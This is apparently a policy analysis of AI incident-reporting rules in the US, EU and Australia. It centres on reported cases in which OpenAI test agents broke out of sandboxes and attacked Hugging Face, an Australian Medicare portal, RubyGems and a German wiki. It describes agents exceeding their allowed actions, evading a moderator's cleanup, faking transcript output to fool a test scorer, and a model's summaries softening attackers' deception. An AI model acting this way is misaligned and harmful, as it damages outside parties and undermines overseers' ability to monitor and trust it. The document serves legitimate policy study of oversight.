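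If the bill had been law and had covered OpenAI's model, OpenAI would probably have had to report its 27 June discovery by 4 July. That was three days before it restarted its tests and a week before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI might have claimed an exception for behaviour that a test was designed to produce, although ExploitGym was not designed to make agents attack OpenAI's own network. With a report, Commerce could at least have asked what the company planned to change.

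Moran's bill also covers near misses. A lab would have to report a serious danger if only luck, a third party's actions or some other cause unrelated to its own safeguards prevented harm. It would not have to report under this provision if its safeguards had worked, which would reduce the number of reports and reward labs for effective controls. The provision also fits the July incident well, since Hugging Face's staff shut the agents out and the agents showed restraint that nobody at OpenAI had planned for.

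The bill would give Commerce much stronger powers than the states have. The department could demand records, compel testimony and impose fines of up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counting as a separate violation. In exchange, nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Hugging Face could still sue using its own logs, but it could not obtain OpenAI's report for its case.

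That protection is reasonable in return for early warnings. But the bill would also stop any federal, state or local government from using the information to regulate the developer, except to respond to a risk to national security or public safety. An agency might learn from a report that a certain kind of test was unsafe, then have to prove it again without using the report before making a rule. Protecting companies from fines for what they promptly disclose would be enough.

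LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists Moran as the only sponsor and shows the bill in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The FRONTIER Act, a wider bill with sponsors from both parties, combines incident reporting with independent audits and risk-management frameworks. It was in the same committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add explicit containment rules to the bill because of the July attack. Ian Reynolds, who manages AI policy at Hugging Face, called for better standardised disclosure.

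The FRONTIER Act would replace all three state laws with a national standard, which would be simpler for companies. A federal agency is also better placed to handle national-security information. But a federal law that kept the states' narrow definition would leave a case like July's just as uncertain. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, also points out that the bill would let anyone, including a lab's own staff, report an incident confidentially, but would not protect those staff from losing their jobs for doing so. Illinois forbids such retaliation against employees who work on these risks.

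*H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, from House Science Committee Republicans, describes a voluntary programme at NIST, the federal standards agency, for collecting reports of AI flaws and failures. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have discussed a broader bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws. At the end of November, no federal law clearly required labs to report breakouts.

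Thallam suggests that Congress set up an incident-reporting regime to prevent more testing failures like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, proposed a voluntary national hub where government could collect and share information about AI accidents and security breaches. He considers the recent failures ordinary security mistakes, which strengthens the case for such a hub, because labs that learn of another's badly configured network can check their own. But a voluntary hub would leave each company to decide what to report.

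## When EU law makes a lab report, and the first test of enforcement

California officials have said that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did report the attack to the European Union, whose AI Act has a broader reporting requirement and allows much larger fines. But the Act mainly regulates products on the European market, and OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that did most of the damage. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such a model. As of early December 2026, the European Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic over their models' escapes.

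### What labs must report

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act applies to providers (roughly, developers) of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. These providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

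Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

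California counts property damage only above $1 billion. The Act sets no minimum, and it covers breaches of rights, which the US state laws leave out. But DLA Piper points out that the Act defines many of these terms loosely or not at all, so a lab has to judge how much harm is "serious".

In September 2025, the Commission published draft guidance on Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission (2025) states that the guidance does not cover Article 55, so its reading of the terms the two articles share only suggests how those terms might apply to frontier developers.

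The voluntary Code of Practice is much more specific. It sets these deadlines for a first report:

| Event | In the Act's definition? | Code's deadline | Did it happen in the July attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days | No |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | Not by name | 5 days | Yes, at Hugging Face |
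| Death | Yes | 10 days | No |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Yes | 15 days | Arguable for rights and property |

The first report must give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence, what the company has done or plans to do, and anything it recommends that the authorities do. The company then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report adds an analysis of the causes, including any safeguards that failed, and any related patterns, such as data on near misses.

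This is far more than the "short and plain statement" that the US states ask for. A full report on the July attack would have to trace how it came about, so it should include the message board that OpenAI staff saw in May and June. But a near miss does not by itself trigger a report under the Code, so the EU would probably not have learned of the June warning in time to prevent the attack either.

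The Code also partly solves the problem that a lab can avoid reporting by not looking for incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must watch outside sources such as news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and third parties a clear way to report problems to them.

Of these texts, only the Act binds every provider. In November 2025, the Commission also published a template for reports on general-purpose models, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes as a means of demonstrating compliance. Meta, which did not sign the Code, must still report without undue delay, but it has not agreed that this means five days.

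### Whether the attack on Hugging Face was serious enough

Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Both conclusions are plausible, although the first is not obvious from the Act's list of harms.

Nobody died or was hurt. Even if Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure, the disruption was not irreversible, because the company could rebuild its machines. It is harder to say whether the harm to property was serious. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the draft guidance for high-risk systems lists the significance of the damaged property and the permanence of the damage among the factors to consider. By that standard most of the damage was modest, since Hugging Face could replace its machines and credentials. It cannot undo the copying of its private source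 code, but a court might not consider that serious harm to property.

The argument from fundamental rights is better. Personal data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and the agents accessed five customer datasets and some records of search queries. If these contained personal data about people in Europe, the attack may have led to a breach of EU data-protection law. But the datasets apparently concerned hacking tests. It is also unclear whose breach would count when one company's agents read another company's files.

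The answer is clearer under the Code, which OpenAI signed. Agents that take administrator-level control of a stranger's servers have plainly caused a serious cybersecurity breach. A lab could argue that a voluntary code cannot add a new harm to the Act's definition, and that the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that also cause a listed harm. That is a reasonable legal argument, but an awkward one for a company that accepted the deadline.

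If the five-day deadline applied, OpenAI seems to have moved quickly enough. It learned on 20 July that its models were responsible, so it had until 25 July to report. It went public on 21 July, and *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, Reuters, 31 July) reports that Commission officials said both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before going public. A briefing is not a formal report, however, and OpenAI's decision to file a formal report does not prove that it had to. The Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a cautious company has good reason to report even when it is unsure that it must.

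A later case could fall outside the duty. If a model from a lab that had not signed the Code took over an outside server, read nothing personal and left everything working, none of the listed harms would have occurred. In a similar incident, OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there, using the site to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so no deadline clearly applied.

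### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

Article 2(8) exempts "research, testing and development" on models that a company has not placed on the market or put into service. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, according to MLex (2026), and it does not address a test that was supposed to stay in a sandbox but ended up on a real company's servers.

The text of the Act strongly supports the narrow reading. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the reporting duty because the model was unreleased, the evaluation was internal, and Article 55(1)(c) applies to models on the market. Read literally, the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes OpenAI's prototype. The definition, reproduced in SpringLex's *Preamble Recitals*, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before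 they are placed on the market".

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, agrees. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that he told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape during development counts as putting it into service.

The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including testing of this kind, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Counting internal use this way would leave little of the exemption, since a lab cannot test a model without using it.

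*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission also said a provider's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". That makes sense for a model that a company later sells, because the company should not be able to ignore dangers it saw during development. It is less useful for a prototype that was never for sale.

A Commission official gave Euronews a simpler rule. "We won't enforce in the testing phase", the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is apt because the case for leaving research alone is much weaker once the risk has reached people outside. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black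 hole" for experimental agents operating in the real world. But these are arguments about what the law should achieve. Scannell objects that its drafters never thought about escapes, and a court may hesitate to fill the gap.

The Commission has a stronger case with the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that Sol has been released and is available in Europe. OpenAI could answer that the prototype did most of the damage. The exact date could also matter, because OpenAI released Sol in July. Still, this argument works with the ordinary meaning of "market". It may also help the Commission with Anthropic, since only one of the first three incidents Anthropic disclosed involved a model it described as an internal research model.

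Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging incidents case by case is "not enough for legal certainty". He said the Act needs updating if the exemption covers escaped models. He is right about the uncertainty, because a lab with five days to decide whether to report needs to know the rule beforehand. Küsters suggests that the Commission use the Code or new guidance to explain how labs should report serious incidents during pre-release testing. He notes that aviation accident investigators have always covered test flights as well as certified ones.

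### The AI Office's powers

The duty to report took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. The office can now demand information, examine models for itself and require a company to reduce a risk. Fines for breaching these duties are limited to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7 per cent reported by Reuters is the maximum for the whole Act.

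A company can also be fined for obstruction. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". This matters when the company holds nearly all the evidence.

People disagree about whether the AI Office can take a model off the market. Scannell told MLex that it cannot. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, said that in extreme cases it could restrict a model's availability in Europe, Agence Europe reported. Soares writes that it can also ask for a model's withdrawal or recall. Sioli and Soares are probably right, but these powers would have done little about the July prototype, which had no customers. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down the model and was using a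 different one. He suggested that regulators might instead require restrictions on internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

The late start could also weaken a case about the attack itself, because OpenAI could object to being fined for conduct that predates the Commission's power to impose fines. It would be easier to penalise a failure to report that continued after 2 August, or poor answers to the Commission's questions.

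The AI Office has limited staff for this work. Earlier in 2026, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. It can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel the Office has opened for people who work with AI developers to report possible violations. This channel could matter because outsiders have found some of the incidents that labs missed or kept quiet.

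### The enforcement record so far

By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies around the world, its first move to enforce the Act. It asked how the companies protect their models from security threats, allow independent testing and monitor models after release.

OpenAI confirmed the German wiki incident on 5 September, after outside researchers had uncovered it. Accounts differ on whether it filed a report. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed the Commission had received a report but would not say when. He added that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The Reuters account is somewhat more credible because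 it names an official. Even if OpenAI did file, the agents had taken over the wiki in the spring, and Reuters found that the company's leaders had known for weeks before they said anything publicly.

The record is clearer on RubyGems, an online registry of software for the Ruby programming language. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

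The known facts don't establish that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident, though Euractiv and Soares both treat it as a failure to file a required report. If OpenAI's account is correct, none of the harms in the Act's definition occurred, and even a failed attempt to exploit a flaw might not count as a serious incident. Euractiv's inference that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly has better support, since the company reported the attack on Hugging Face, the gravest of its known incidents. Under either reading, OpenAI itself decided whether to report, and the public learned about RubyGems from other people.

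On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, the AI Office had judged the documents the companies provided voluntarily insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said its security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

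By November, the Commission was asking more pointed questions. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about effects in the EU is especially important because the Commission's case for applying the Act to an escaped model depends on those effects.

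A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Some outlets have described this as an investigation. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said in October that the EU "is investigating" both companies, and Fischer and Presta wrote of an investigation into OpenAI.

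But formal proceedings may be close. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. If the Commission took that approach, it would not have to prove that any incident was serious enough to report, but it would still have to deal with the research exemption.

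A fine would also have political consequences. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. In an open letter, which Uuk summarises, several European non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell have still urged EU leaders to use all the Act's powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also ask the EU to build the capacity to check what labs tell it, since the most demanding duties now depend on the companies' own declarations.

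## When a lab must tell the victims and the public

In August 2026 OpenAI found that one of its models had broken into an Australian government health website, and the company took about a month to warn the agency that ran the site. The AI laws in the United States and the EU concern reports to government, and those reports may never reach the owner of a system that a model has entered. A lab may also have to explain itself to the public and, if it is a listed company, to investors. These audiences need different information at different times.

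| Who needs to know | What they can do with the information | When it is most useful | What triggers a legal duty in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims, including people whose data a victim holds | Close the way in, replace passwords, save logs, watch for fraud | Within hours or days | Exposure of certain personal information |
| The public | Judge the lab and look for similar trouble elsewhere | Once victims have had a chance to protect themselves | No general duty |
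| Investors | Decide what the company's shares are worth | Before they trade on outdated information | A listed company decides that an incident is material |

A lab can tell the victims without telling the public. Google, for instance, contacted the three companies that Gemini had broken into but told the public nothing until a newspaper asked.

### What disclosure law requires

All 50 US states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain types of personal information, and some also require notice to a regulator, as Merken and Scarcella explain. This information usually includes a name combined with a bank account, medical or government identity number. No comprehensive federal law requires such notice. California gives companies 30 days to notify people, while some other states require only that they do so without unreasonable delay.

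These laws put the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data. That makes sense for ordinary crime, since intruders don't notify their victims. But when the intruder is a lab's agent, the lab may be the only party that knows about the break-in, and breach-notice law does not require it to tell the victim. A driver who hits a parked car, by contrast, usually has to leave a name and address, whoever was at fault.

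Some industries have stricter rules. A US hospital must tell patients about a breach of their records within 60 days. A bank must tell its regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer incident has seriously disrupted its services, even if no personal data leaked. But these rules protect hospital patients and bank customers, and they usually don't apply to AI labs.

The securities rule is meant to inform investors. A listed company has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company may not unreasonably delay that decision. It must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and the likely effect on its own business. The rule covers only incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information in them, so it may not apply if a Google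 model breaks into a stranger's server and leaves Google's systems unharmed.

This rule does not cover private companies, which OpenAI and Anthropic still were in July. Securities fraud laws do apply when private companies sell shares, but those laws mostly punish misleading statements and rarely silence.

A serious break-in can therefore fall outside all of these laws. Suppose an agent copies source code and server keys from a small private software company but reads no customer records. State law doesn't require the company to notify anyone, no industry rule applies, and it has no public shareholders. The lab has no duty to tell the company, although anyone with the keys could use them to get back in. Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks by rogue agents exposed no personal data, so this is the usual case.

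### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare, runs a website of statistics on medical spending. In June OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model on research questions like those a user might ask. One question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI said the model had trouble finding the figure and "took actions that we had not authorised it to take" (quoted in Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*).

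On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), the model found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

The government later released to parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show how it learned of the break-in. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, during a review of old test and training runs that followed the Hugging Face attack. The team emailed Services Australia 29 days later, at 2.42 am on 10 September, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the email on the afternoon of 11 September,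 almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office did not hear about the break-in until nine days after the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), he had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" and had notified the government in an unacceptable way. He ordered an urgent review and asked for advice on whether to refer the matter to the police. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, had met Altman earlier that month and said Altman had not mentioned the breach.

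The Australian government was slow too, as its staff took nine days to pass the news to the top. The email's wording may have contributed. OpenAI wrote that its model had "identified" a "security vulnerability", which is how an outside researcher would report a flaw. OpenAI did disclose that the model had read internal files and created a test file on the server, and it offered a briefing. But a busy reader could easily have mistaken this admission of a break-in for a routine tip.

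OpenAI also wrote in the 10 September email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its apology on 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Anyone who relied on the email would have had less reason to change passwords.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that OpenAI notified the three other affected Australian bodies on different dates: the Victorian health department on 10 September, the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day of Albanese's announcement. Agents had used an exposed key to query the Victorian department's reporting system. At the institute, the agents failed to get past access controls and what they downloaded was apparently public, so a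 later notice there is easier to defend. But OpenAI's review had identified all four cases by mid-August.

OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company waited until it had finished investigating before writing to the agencies, so that it could give them a full account, but conceded that it should have told them its early findings. On 6 October, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, the company admitted that it had botched its handling of the incident (The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026)). OpenAI also promised a taskforce of local experts from outside the company, which is due by the end of the year to propose better rules for reporting such cases.

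On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. The recommendation on reporting is weaker than the headline of Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) implies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes it as asking the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". A duty to report to the government would have covered the Medicare breach, where the government was also the victim. It might not help a private company in the same position unless officials passed the warning on.

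### Whether a lab can justify waiting

OpenAI delayed because its investigation was unfinished, which is a reasonable ground in general. An early notice may be wrong, and a company that has to correct itself looks careless or dishonest. But OpenAI waited a month and still sent an email that it later had to correct. A lab also needs the victim's help to finish the investigation, because the victim's logs show what the agent did on its servers. Many organisations delete their logs after a few weeks or months, and the break-in was 12 weeks old by the time OpenAI wrote to Services Australia.

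False alarms are a better reason for some delay. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and a search that large will turn up many events that look like break-ins but are not. If labs sent a warning about each one, small organisations would waste time on them and might ignore a real one. This justifies taking a few days to check each case before contacting anyone. It does not explain a further month's delay after the security team had written up the Medicare break-in, and OpenAI did not give false alarms as the reason.

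A lab may also worry that publicity will lead criminals to a flaw before anyone has fixed it. That is a good reason to keep technical details from the public for a while, but it is also a reason to tell the victim immediately, because the owner of the system is the one who can fix it.

Security researchers have long handled this problem through coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. In 2025 the team also began announcing the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving details that would help an attacker.

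OpenAI's email resembled the first step of coordinated disclosure, but it came a month late. A responsible researcher also stops once the flaw is proven and does not take the owner's files, whereas OpenAI's model had used the flaw to copy internal material. That is closer to the cases for which Project Zero allows seven days. The usual 90 days would also be far too long for most break-ins by agents. Software makers need that time partly to write and test a fix for a product with many users, while the owner of a single website can take it offline the same day.

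Existing disclosure laws also limit who can decide on a delay. Under the securities rule, a company can postpone its disclosure only if the US attorney general agrees that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Many state breach laws allow a delay when the police ask for one. A lab whose agent has broken into someone else's system currently decides alone whether to delay, although it has an interest in keeping quiet.

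A reasonable rule would require a lab to warn the victim as soon as it has good reason to believe that its model got in. The lab should contact someone responsible for security directly, explain what it knows and what it is still checking, and send corrections later. It could delay telling the public until the victim has closed the security gap, or for a fixed period of perhaps a few weeks, whichever is shorter. Victims deserve some say in the timing. Australian officials, for example, worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. But victims should not have a veto, since an organisation with poor security may want to keep the breach secret. OpenAI acted much faster in the Hugging Face case, but by then Hugging Face had already published its own account of the attack.

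### When outsiders find out first

DseWiki, the German programmers' wiki that OpenAI's agents took over in the spring, had no investigators like Hugging Face's. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes agents that were meant to do web research and discovered that they could also write to public wikis. Their tasks seem to have had a time limit, and they left answers for one another to save time.

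The agents posted test links on another wiki on 11 May and began using DseWiki on 24 May. On 2 June a moderator noticed what looked like spam and cleaned it up. The agents returned on 16 June and made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they saw that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ" so that those would be deleted last. Their activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst at the start of July.

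Nobody publicly connected the edits with OpenAI until outside researchers found them in late August (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*). The four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, published their findings and the data on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day.

OpenAI's confirmation left out what the company had known and when. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff, but this does not address the claim about executives.

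Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack, partly because the wiki received visits from the company's internet addresses just before the edits stopped. The visits are suggestive, but alone they do not show who at OpenAI looked at the wiki or what they understood. If he is right, OpenAI withheld an important part of the story from the outside researchers who investigated the July attack.

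OpenAI defended its silence by saying that the wiki incident resembled misbehaviour it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. Even Mowshowitz accepts that the incident revealed no new abilities. That may make a separate public announcement less necessary, but it doesn't affect whether OpenAI should have warned the moderator, who was cleaning up after its agents. Earlier, after the July attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked the company whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan says it refused to answer.

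On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary process for investigating and disclosing unwanted behaviour, along with six reports on cases from the previous six months. It had emailed Services Australia six days earlier, but Australians learned of the Medicare breach from their prime minister the following week. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that legislators should widen the existing transparency laws, which would not have covered these events.

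Outsiders can discover suspicious activity, but they often need the lab's records to be sure who caused it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published its own investigation on 5 October. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the investigation found unpublished edits by OpenAI's agents and attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. Agents had also tried and failed to misuse a public note-taking tool. The foundation could say only that the agents behind some of the notes left there were "likely operated by OpenAI".

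A lab facing such an allegation can usually check its own records faster than anyone else. It should preserve the evidence and promptly say whether the agents were its own and when it first knew. It should also give the site's operator the times, accounts and internet addresses needed to find the rest of the activity. Outside researchers can be wrong, so the lab does not have to accept every accusation. OpenAI disputed the claim that its agents had tried to exploit a flaw in RubyGems. But a denial is much more persuasive if the lab releases the records that support it.

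Small sites like DseWiki depend most on the lab to tell them what happened. Wikimedia had staff who could investigate for themselves, while DseWiki had a moderator deleting pages by hand.

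## Who investigates, and with what access

Most of the facts needed to judge a lab are in its own records, which a victim such as Hugging Face cannot see. Hugging Face contacted the FBI, which can compel a company to hand over evidence, but the FBI looks for crimes, and no US agency has the job of finding out why an AI accident happened. OpenAI chose the outside investigators for the July attack and agreed on the terms with them.

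The more of an investigation the company controls, the less independent it is. A company with enough control can choose a friendly investigator, leave out awkward questions, limit which records, staff and models the investigator sees, and edit or block the final report. An investigator who depends on fees from labs also has a reason to please them in order to get the next job.

### Six days at OpenAI

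On 29 July, eight days after OpenAI admitted its models' part in the attack, METR and Redwood Research agreed to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. The plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited the three back twice in August, for a total of six days.

They had seven questions to answer. Six were about which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything and whether they cooperated with each other. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

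The team reconstructed the agents' 70,000 messages and files from 1.2 million entries on their main message board. It also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Of the 1,200 or so agents on the board, 533 had been there for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of those 533 took part.

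The return visits gave the investigators about four times as many transcripts as they had seen in the first two days. OpenAI initially supplied about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it gave them 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. To test the larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they now had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

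METR reports that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the flaw specified in each task and warned that any other approach would fail. This makes it harder to blame the agents' behavior on loosely worded instructions. But METR paraphrases the instructions, and telling agents to use a particular flaw does not explicitly forbid them from accessing other companies' computers.

Some of the evidence was false because the agents, trying to fool the test's scorer, had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain such fakes. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print the word "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes the team found were small, obvious trials, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they meant to deceive the scorer, not people. A more skilful fake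 would have been harder to find. OpenAI also did not copy the message board until 20 July, by which time agents had administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents deleted or changed messages before then, but cannot rule it out.

Three people could not read transcripts this long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do most of the reading. Its agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of which was wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

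Sol also tended to adopt the attackers' perspective. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent label, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the episode, it replied that the first summary may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents had approved the change. Using another developer's model on OpenAI's own machines would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, though that model would perhaps have been less capable.

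### How independent the investigation was

Critics argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI had so much control over it. OpenAI did choose the investigators, but it chose METR, which was already pressing for outside investigations and had published a proposal for them the day before it agreed on the terms.

The scope is the weakest part. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the company's own inquiry or its planned repairs. They also left aside how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreed period began on 26 June, so it excluded the signs in May. As a result, the report covers the agents' conduct in detail but barely covers OpenAI's. The company's account is still the only source on why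 staff let the test run continue on 27 June.

Access was better. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and they included the agents' raw reasoning, which labs rarely show to outsiders. But the investigators could not run the experimental model that made up about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and said its own researchers could not use it either. Securing a dangerous model this way is sensible, but nobody could then test how it would behave if, for example, its task were solvable.

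OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and cut some details of how it had trained and used the experimental model. The investigators had secured the right to describe the terms of their work. They said that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers therefore know roughly where the cuts are but must trust the investigators about how much the cuts matter.

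METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence. It also needs labs to invite it back, which is probably a stronger pressure than money. METR admits that its worry about discouraging labs from calling in outsiders affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Still, the investigation was more than public relations, because it contradicted OpenAI's first explanation of why the agents had attacked.

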